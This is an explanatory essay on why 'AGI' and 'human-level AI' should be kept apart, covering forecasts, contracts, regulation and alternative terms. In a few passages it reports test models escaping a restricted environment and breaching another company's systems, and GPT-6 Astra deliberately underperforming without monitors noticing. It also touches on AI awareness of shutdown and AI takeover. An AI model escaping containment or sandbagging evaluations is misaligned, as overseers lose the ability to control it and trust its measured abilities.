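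The factor also depends on the choice of tests. All five of Krakauer's main tests are written questions with easily checked answers. If the models had also had to load a dishwasher, most would have scored close to zero, and the 90 percent figure would not have reflected that gap.

### Which combinations exist

Narrow systems exist at every level, from the chess programs of 1966 to Stockfish. General systems are harder to place because the table of four combinations gives each system only one level. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, plays unfamiliar games perfectly but does laundry very badly. On cognitive tasks alone, the best models of late 2026 belong with human adults in the cell for high generality and high level, or very near it. If physical work counts too, they are general systems that are above human level in some domains and below it in others.

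The only serious candidates for the cell with high generality and low level are the language models of about 2023. They belong there if generality means the range of tasks a system can attempt with some success. If it means the ability to learn nearly anything a person can, there is too little evidence to say whether they belong, and the models that show strong signs of such learning are no longer weak. The weak stage, if there was one, lasted about three years.

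## What goes wrong when the two are equated

Anyone who treats "AGI" and "human-level AI" as one idea has to apply both terms or neither to a model that masters unfamiliar games but can't do the laundry. Either choice leads to conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Some of the resulting mistakes are simple errors of reasoning, while others appear in forecasts, news coverage and a very large contract.

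### "Not human-level, so not general, so not yet a concern"

People often reason that an AI isn't human-level because it does worse than people at many things. They take AGI to mean human-level AI, so they conclude that the system isn't an AGI. They also take the dangers under discussion to be dangers of AGI, so they conclude that those dangers must still be in the future.

Part of this reasoning appeared in September 2026, after Jensen Huang called GPT-6 Astra AGI. According to ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026), several users of X objected that Astra couldn't match human thinking and adaptability under all conditions. They were right if AGI means matching people in this way, but a system can fall short of people under many conditions and still be able to learn a very wide range of tasks.

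People seldom say outright that an AI system is not yet a concern because it is not AGI, but OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft rested on a similar assumption. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's licenses covered only "pre-AGI technology", and that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived. The agreement therefore treated anything short of AGI as an ordinary product. OpenAI had still not declared any of its models AGI in July 2026, when it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a restricted environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

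Arbital argues more generally that some properties could follow from generality even without human-level performance. Its example is big-picture awareness, roughly an AI's understanding that there is a world beyond its task, that people built it, and that they can change it or shut it down. Like the plan to wake Lee Sedol with a phone call, this takes facts from several domains but no great skill in any of them, so a mediocre general mind could have it even though the best chess program could not.

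Astra provides some evidence. ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* reports that in some tests the model deliberately performed below its true ability without the monitoring systems noticing. To do that, a model has to understand that it is being measured and what a low score would achieve. Fried describes evaluations designed to find out whether Astra *could* evade oversight, so the results measure its abilities and not necessarily what it would do unprompted. Since Astra is far above human level at some tasks, its results can't show that a weak general mind would have the same awareness, but they do show that a model can have some awareness of its situation while still failing at much routine office work.

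Human level is also a late point to start paying attention. Arbital ranks levels of AI capability and lists what an AI's operators should expect at each one.

| Rung | What the operators should expect |
|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | No surprising tactics |
| Infrahuman | Some surprising tactics, but no surprise at the overall performance |
| Par-human | People can't count on winning a contest, or on any barrier that about human ability could get past |
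| High-human | The AI will probably see the strategies that a person would see |
| Superhuman | Some things that people find impossible may become possible |
| Efficient | The AI sees every opportunity that a person sees |
| Strongly superhuman | The AI may act faster than people can react, or win from a much worse position |

On this ladder, surprises begin one rung below par-human. The ladder also applies to one domain at a time, so the same system can be superhuman at finding security flaws and infrahuman at handling dishes. Calling the system "not human-level" overall hides this difference.

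A defender of the original reasoning could reply that an AI's knowledge that its operators can shut it down is harmless if it has no way to stop them. That is a good reply if the AI is weaker than its operators at every relevant skill. But people usually point to whatever the AI does badly, which is reassuring only if the harm requires that skill. A program can win at StarCraft without understanding emotions, and one that can't load a dishwasher may still be able to break into a server.

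### "General, so balanced like a person"

Other people accept that a system is general, take "general" to mean "human-level", and expect the system to have the same balance of strengths and weaknesses as a person. News coverage encourages this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes AGI as AI that can "learn and reason like humans".

The expectation works well for people, and exams are useful shortcuts partly because we can assume that those who pass have many other abilities. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also remember a client's name and notice when they have never heard of a case. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. Yet models of that generation also made up court cases.

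Human abilities are uneven too. Scientific American notes that evolution gave us adaptable reasoning but also a skull that limits how much we can store. Our abilities look even to us because we use them as the scale. If a chart shows each ability as a percentage of typical human performance, the typical human scores 100 percent on everything by definition, and every other kind of mind looks jagged.

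When someone begins to explain what might happen once "human-level AI" arrives, a listener may interrupt to say that AIs won't have a humanlike balance of abilities. Arbital reports that this "gotcha" derails the discussion often enough that it may be best to avoid the phrase entirely.

The listener is right about the balance, but that matters only for some arguments. Suppose the speaker is claiming that wages may fall once human-level AI can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people. Superhuman arithmetic doesn't weaken this claim, so the interruption is a distraction.

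Suppose the claim is that the first human-level AI will speed up research no more than one additional scientist would. This assumes the AI has a scientist's speed, memory and cost as well as a scientist's judgment. An AI with good judgment that can also read a thousand papers in an hour and run as a thousand copies is not comparable to one additional scientist, so pointing out these differences is a serious objection here.

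### "Large effects begin at human level"

Games show that a machine doesn't need all our skills to get our results. The first chess programs to beat the best grandmasters probably still had worse intuition about positions, but they won because they could search through so many more moves. AI could therefore change everything before it surpasses humans at every relevant task, which is when people often expect that change to happen.

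Go programs that could beat the best players in normal games turned out to have a weakness involving encirclement, and intermediate players who knew about it could beat them. Before the weakness was found, anyone listing the skills of a Go champion would probably have included the one these programs lacked.

The same may be true of research. Good scientists have a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI may lack it for a long time. But an AI that can try every promising idea and sort through the results might not need that sense. This should work best when each attempt takes little time and money and the results are easy to check, as with computer programs and mathematical proofs. It would help much less with a drug trial that takes years.

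AI can also speed up research while people still do part of the work. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster than people, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
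|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes an estimate by Greg Brockman that recent models had gone from doing about 20 percent of a user's tasks to about 80 percent. If those tasks took equal amounts of time, the maximum speed-up would have risen from 1.25 times to 5 times, even though the AI still couldn't do a fifth of the work. This crude calculation assumes that people keep the same tasks and do them one after another, but it shows how AI can have large effects before it matches people at everything.

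Human level does matter to some extent, though. If AI is very fast, the few tasks that still require a person limit the whole project, and the largest speed-up comes when the last of them no longer does. Even then, the speed-up comes from AI being faster than people. For an AI that did all the work at exactly human speed, $p = 1$ and $s = 1$, so the formula gives a speed-up of 1, which means no gain. Such an AI could still help if it were cheap enough to run in large numbers.

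Treating meanings of AGI as successive thresholds can hide effects of this kind. Mondaq's *Special Edition*, a guide for business leaders, describes four meanings, each supposedly a higher target than the one before: reasoning, acting in the world, having inner experience, and behaving morally and socially. According to the guide, AI has reached the first but has "a long way to go" on the second, because it remains far behind people in complex and unfamiliar settings. Yet the guide also notes that Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit well-protected systems unaided, which is a large effect in the world for a system that hasn't reached the second target.

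We also don't know where, if anywhere, inner experience belongs on a scale of ability. Most people think animals deserve moral consideration, though animals can't do most of what AI models already do. It is not clear why an AI would have to match people at reasoning or office work before it could suffer. We understand consciousness too poorly to know whether any level of ability is relevant.

Human level is easier to defend as the latest point at which AI's effects on work and research could begin. If AI can do everything people can, and do it more cheaply, those effects will surely have started. But someone who wants to prepare for them needs to know how early they could begin.

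### What Brockman and Huang could have meant

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that future observers might see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman's personal view was "I think we're there", but *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he left readers to decide for themselves. OpenAI's launch materials did not claim that it had achieved AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

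Three days later, Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning, whether people credited Astra, the model before it or the one after. AGI Society observed that neither defined AGI. Their earlier remarks, OpenAI's documents and the critics' objections suggest several definitions.

| Possible meaning of "AGI" | Who has used it | Does Astra qualify? |
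|---|---|---|
| An AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars | Huang, earlier in 2026 | Huang thought AI had reached this point before Astra |
| AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, with uneven skill | Brockman, earlier in 2026 | Possibly, but it still fails at many office workflows |
| Systems that are generally smarter than humans | OpenAI | It depends on how much each ability counts |
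| Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Nobody has shown this |
| AI that matches human thinking under all conditions | Critics on X | No |

Huang's case is the stranger of the two. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was the second time he had declared it that year. R&D World reports that when he made the first declaration, he also put the odds of 100,000 of these app-making agents building a company like Nvidia at zero percent. His September announcement was news only if he had since adopted a stricter meaning of AGI, and he didn't state one.

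Brockman's earlier description is much closer to a claim about generality. He predicted that AGI would be "jagged" but would have a minimum level of skill at almost anything people do on a computer. On that reading, Brockman and the critics on X could both be right, because a model with such a minimum could still fall well short of people under many conditions. Their disagreement would then be about how high Astra's minimum is, and test results on ordinary computer work could help settle it.

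Some objections to the announcements used evidence about level to answer a claim about generality. Live Science reports that Astra and its predecessor both scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of many tests. This is a fair reason to doubt that Astra was better overall, but an average can't show whether it became more general. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, was more careful. Live Science quotes him as saying that Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization" and that ARC Prize wasn't claiming it was AGI.

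Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, answered Huang with a definite test. AGI Society describes a list of ten tasks that Marcus wrote with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The list is specific, but three of its tasks require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays, and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. A system would have to succeed at one of these three to reach eight, so almost every human would fail this test of generality.

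*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of situation an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared term makes people think they share a goal when they don't. Siegler says more bluntly that AGI has become a marketing term. Huang's post also mentioned that 400,000 more GPUs, the chips Nvidia sells, were about to come online. His commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but a claim this vague is useful for publicity because no test result can refute it.

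### Forecasts of human-level AI

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines could replace human workers, which they described in two ways. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

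| Wording | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50 percent dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. This is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the occupation date should be the same or earlier. Perhaps "task" made people think of something short and well defined, while "occupation" made them think of a nurse or a plumber dealing with whatever comes up that day.

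AI has changed so much since 2023 that these dates are mainly of historical interest, but the difference between them still shows that "human-level" is ambiguous even when a survey defines it with some care. It doesn't show that the researchers confused human level with generality, since neither question was about generality.

Writers confuse the two when they report 2047 or 2116 as the year experts expect AGI. The survey questions behind both dates were about machines that outperform workers at everything, but an AI might be able to learn almost any task long before it could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The dates are therefore probably too late as forecasts of general AI.

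### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the clause's terms changed.

| Period | How the companies would decide | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board would apply the charter's definition | Microsoft's licenses excluded AGI |
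| 2023 agreement, as reported in 2024 | AI able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's access to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel would verify it | Revenue payments and some of Microsoft's rights |
| Since April 2026 | No decision needed | Nothing |

The profit test replaced a vague idea with a number, but profit measures neither how general a system is nor its level of ability. A narrow system could pass if it made enough money, and competitors offering something similar for less could cause a very general system to fail.

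The panel restored expert judgment, and its verdict would have large consequences. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, the company would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion.

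The companies dropped the arrangement six months later. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on April 27, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the wording that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Microsoft therefore no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI to know what the two companies owe each other (Quartz, 2026).

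Brockman confirmed at the September briefing that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. A year earlier, a formal declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI could have started a process that ended its payments to Microsoft. By September 2026, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting the contract.

### A law about generality with no human-level test

Rules for general AI can be written without mentioning human level. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. "Competently" sets some minimum level, but that level isn't defined by human performance, so a model that did everything a little worse than an average adult could still fall under the law.

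The Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The main criterion is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so models are compared with other AI. The Act presumes that a model meets this criterion if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The strongest models would face the stricter rules even if all of them were below human level.

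"Significant generality" is vague, because the Act doesn't say how many tasks a model must perform or how different they must be. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested also using training computation as a sign of generality, this time with a threshold of 10²³ operations, for models that can generate language, images or video. The guidelines exempt a model that used that much computation but can only transcribe speech. The exception is sensible, because a large amount of training can go into a narrow skill. Computation is therefore only a rough substitute for generality, though it is easier to measure.

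The Act also has gaps that a better definition wouldn't fix. For example, Constantin points out that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. But the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 without regulators first having to decide whether anyone had built AGI.

### Is the equation harmless if authors define their terms?

Some authors deliberately equate AGI with human-level AI and say so, as Genewein and colleagues do in their Google DeepMind report. The shorthand does little harm within the report, because readers can replace it with the full definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to stop treating AGI as its main goal, but they accept that some researchers who pursue it avoid the illusion of consensus. One example they give is Morris and colleagues, who openly call for more study of the disagreements behind different accounts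 of AGI.

The defense is weaker when a claim is discussed outside the document that defines its terms. Scientific American's article about shifting definitions accurately quotes OpenAI's charter, including the requirement that AGI outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Two paragraphs later, it describes the panel that would verify AGI and raises the question of how the experts will decide "when human-level intelligence has been achieved". This wrongly equates the two, because an AI that only equaled people at their jobs would be human-level without meeting the charter's standard.

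Writers can also easily combine claims that use different definitions by accident. Suppose someone pairs the survey's date of 2047 with the description of AGI in the report by Genewein and colleagues. The survey's machines have to beat people at every task, while the report's AGI only has to match the median person at most cognitive tasks. The result is a forecast that nobody made, and its date is probably too late because the report's standard is much easier to meet.

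Defining AGI as human-level also leaves no short name for a general system that is less capable than people. Readers who learn the term this way may never ask whether such a system could exist, or whether it would matter.

Writers who separate the two ideas still have to define "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it works with, and its ability to handle tasks it didn't see in training. They also cite a finding that most papers don't define generality even when their argument depends on it.

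## What to write instead of "AGI" or "human-level AI"

Even technology executives now complain about the term "AGI". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 be the year that the AI industry stops crowing about AGI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called it "outdated", and that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called it marketing "hypnosis". There is no agreed replacement. People use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for several purposes, and a phrase that suits one may be useless for another.

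### Dropping "human-level"

Arbital warns that "human-level" derails discussions and suggests "par-human" instead, applied to one domain at a time. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a LessWrong post, also argues for dropping the phrase, because people can use it to dismiss an AI for anything it can't do, such as inventing salsa recipes, or for losing to the best players of the board game Diplomacy, although no human is best at everything either. The post adds that the phrase is so vague that readers may take it to imply consciousness, which all people have, and conclude that AI becomes dangerous only when it becomes conscious.

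One commenter defended "human-level AI" as useful for hypothetical systems that are neither clearly below nor clearly above people overall. The post's author saw no reason why the risks should jump when AI becomes smarter than half of humanity. That is a good point about risk, but readers who want to know about jobs need a comparison with people. "Par-human" doesn't help them much, because it is unfamiliar and writers would still have to say which people they mean.

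Dropping "human-level AI" also removes an ambiguity. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes "human-level" intelligence (thinking as well as people do) from "human-like" intelligence (thinking the way people do). Deep Blue, for example, played chess above human level but not in a human-like way.

### Spelling out the idea, or adding the level

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares usually avoid both terms and describe what they mean in more detail. They point out that "AIs are now generally intelligent" could mean that AI has gained whatever allowed humans to build a civilization, or only that people now argue about whether humans or AIs are smarter.

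A full description is the most accurate alternative, but it won't fit in a headline. Yudkowsky and Soares use the shorthand "smarter-than-human AI" for AI that has the "spark of generality" separating humans from chimpanzees, and that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. They call this definition very rough, but it sets separate conditions for generality and level of ability, which most definitions of AGI do not.

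"Median human-level AGI", the full term from Genewein and colleagues, is a short phrase that does something similar. It keeps a term readers know and allows for "infrahuman AGI" and "superhuman AGI". This is probably the easiest remedy, but people drop the qualifier, as Genewein and colleagues do.

Shane Legg has used a different pair of names, "minimal AGI" and "full AGI". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers all of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. These names are short, but a reader could easily take "minimal AGI" to mean a general system much weaker than people.

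*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* would reserve "AGI" for a lower standard than the best human performance. It suggests "weak ASI" for a system that equals the best humans and "strong ASI" for one far above them. These terms make clear which level of human performance a system is being compared with, though many readers will find it strange to call a superintelligence weak.

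### Naming an effect

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately includes systems that lack many human abilities. An AI that only sped up a few important sciences might qualify. The term suits people who care mainly about consequences, since they don't have to decide whether a system is general or human-level.

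The main drawback is that nobody can confirm the effect until it is well under way. Karnofsky therefore added a more detailed definition with three alternatives. One is AI that can do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that earned over half of the world's wages in 2016. Observers could check that earlier, but Karnofsky calls the detailed definition "far from precise" and notes that neither definition strictly implies the other.

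Later authors have changed the meaning of "transformative AI". *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes one definition that requires only the *potential* for broad and practically irreversible change. It quotes another, from the research group Epoch, based on what would happen if people deployed the AI widely. An AI that sat unused in a laboratory could meet either of these definitions, but not Karnofsky's first one. "Transformative" also sounds milder than Karnofsky intended. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Karnofsky worked, published a note explaining that it meant something far larger than people usually mean by "transformative technologies".

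A writer can also name a more specific event. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a cloud, which is a good enough landmark from far away. Today's best AI is inside the cloud, meeting some definitions of AGI and falling well short of others. She advises people who expect a sudden change to name its trigger. AI that does all AI research by itself could lead to an intelligence explosion, while AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, permanent job losses. One might arrive years before the other, and the term "AGI" doesn't make clear which is meant.

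Toner suggests that people who only mean that AI still has a long way to go should say so, or use "superintelligence", which is also vague but still far enough away to be a useful reference point. One user replied in LessWrong's discussion of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* that superintelligence may be close in fields where results are easy to check. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have strengthened that objection.

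In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes the milestone of a "self-sufficient AI population": AI systems, with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. The milestone matters for AI takeover because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves.

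It also has drawbacks. Whether the population exists depends on how widely people deploy AI as well as on what it can do. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs in the supply chain and nobody knows whether AI could replace them. Such a population would also be a dangerously late warning sign, so she advises against waiting for it before taking precautions.

### Naming a bundle of abilities

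In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", which he finds imprecise and too associated with science fiction and hype. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment, and can work alone on tasks that take weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, separately or together, at 10 to 100 times human speed.

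The list covers speed and number of copies, which most definitions of AGI leave out. But it requires all of its properties at once, and they may arrive at different times. An AI that outperformed Nobel winners but cost too much to run in more than a thousand copies would not qualify, although its effects could be enormous. Readers also learn almost nothing from the phrase "powerful AI" without the list.

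Even a detailed definition can shift. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats the list and then asks readers to imagine 50 million people who are all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". That is a higher standard than the one in the list, which is being smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields.

### Giving up AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a new name for AGI would not be enough. They want researchers to replace the single goal of AGI with many specific goals, and to involve more disciplines and affected communities in choosing them. One of their reasons is scientific. If researchers call a result progress toward AGI without defining AGI, nobody can say what finding would prove them wrong.

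To the objection that better definitions would solve these problems, they reply that some such efforts may help. But they argue that people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also doubt that careful definitions can remove the hype from words like "intelligence".

The advice from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is useful to people who fund or plan research, but less useful to a journalist reporting a company's claim to have built AGI. They suggest that if the field does want a shared goal, it should be supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI.

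### A checklist for any claim

Whichever term a writer chooses, a claim about general or human-level AI should answer five questions.

1. What range of tasks does it cover? The writer should also say whether the system can do the tasks already or could only learn them, a distinction that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* uses to sort definitions of AGI.
2. At what level does the system perform?
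3. Who is the comparator?
4. How much time and money may the system use, and what tools and practice does it get?
5. Does the claim concern one system or several?

Claims about what AI can do often leave out cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends continue. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 or less in eight years, since 4⁸ is about 65,000. "AI can do this" could therefore become true for a small business eight years after it became true for a giant company.

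A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Toner's essay asks when humans first became able to design a Moon rocket. The usual answer is the 1960s. Another is the Stone Age, because people already had the ability but lacked the right environment. A third is never, because no one can do it alone in a room with a notepad. The answer depends on the tools and the number of people assumed, and people give all three kinds of answer about AI.

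The proposed terms answer the checklist to different degrees.

| Term | Range of tasks | Level and comparator | Time and cost | One or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median human-level AGI | Most cognitive tasks | The median person today | Not stated | One |
| Smarter-than-human AI | A wide range of difficult tasks | Better than the most capable individuals | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transformative AI (wages version) | Work that earned over half of world wages in 2016 | Able to do the work unaided | About the cost of human workers | Either |
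| Powerful AI | Most relevant fields, through a computer | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | 10 to 100 times human speed; no price | Millions of copies |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Everything needed to maintain and copy itself | Able to survive without people | Indefinitely; no price | Many, with robots and factories |

### Three sentences, rewritten

**"AGI will arrive by 2030."** This sentence leaves all five questions unanswered and omits the forecaster's confidence. Tom's Guide's October 2026 article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* obscures these details by presenting one forecast by Demis Hassabis as being about AGI, "human-level AI" and AI that can "think like a human".

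The missing details can change the date by years. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, which would be 2031 to 2034. He could therefore agree with "AGI by 2030" in one sense and doubt it in the other. Hassabis's new date of 2028 or 2029 looks similar to Legg's, but Toner quotes Hassabis defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. If he still means that, he expects something like full AGI years before Legg does. A clearer report of Legg's view would be:

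> Shane Legg gives a 50 percent chance that by 2028 an AI agent will be able to do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects AI to cover the full range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years later.

This still leaves out cost, which a reporter could ask about. In *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, Zach also passes on the advice to ask when lesser abilities will appear, in what order, and how far apart.

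**"This model is not AGI because it fails at a child's puzzle."** This names one task and hints at a comparator. If AGI means matching people at everything, a single failure is enough, so the sentence is true but tells us little. If AGI means being able to learn in many domains, we need to know whether the model improved with practice and how it did elsewhere. With invented figures, a better version would be:

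> Working alone, the model solved 4 of 20 sliding-block puzzles that most eight-year-olds solve within ten minutes. It did no better after 50 practice puzzles, but it learned three unrelated games in an hour.

The writer should name the software too, because it can change a score greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

**"Once AI is human-level it can do any job."** "Human-level" suggests an ordinary person, but an ordinary person can't remove an appendix or fly an airliner. "Any job" also includes physical work, which many definitions of AGI exclude. And an AI that can do a job may cost more than the worker. A more careful version would be:

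> If AI systems can do every task in a job as well as people trained for it, without help and for less than their wages, employers will be able to replace those people.

Like Nilsson's employment test, this doesn't require AGI. It also leaves open whether laws or customers will keep people in some jobs anyway.

### The case for keeping the familiar word

The best argument for "AGI" is that readers already know it. Willison makes a similar case for "AI" over "large language model" in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*. The longer term is more accurate, but he had to explain it at the start of every article. Someone who replaces "AGI" with "self-sufficient AI population" will have to explain that term too.

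Even critics of the term "AGI" find it hard to give up. Milan, in *AGI considered harmful*, observes that people routinely say AGI isn't well specified and then discuss when it will arrive. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, admits to writing a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, though one of its central arguments is that nobody can define the term.

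The substitutes are vague too. "Transformative AI", for example, has competing definitions. Toner accepts that vague words such as "justice" can be useful as long as listeners understand roughly what the speaker means, but with "AGI" they often no longer do. That matters a great deal in a forecast or a contract, where the meaning determines whether a claim is true, and much less when a writer is naming a field of research or quoting Jensen Huang.

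A writer can keep "AGI" for general systems, state their level of ability at first mention, and describe those abilities in full wherever a conclusion depends on them. "Human-level" is easier to replace, because a phrase like "as well as a trained accountant" is just as easy to understand and much more specific.
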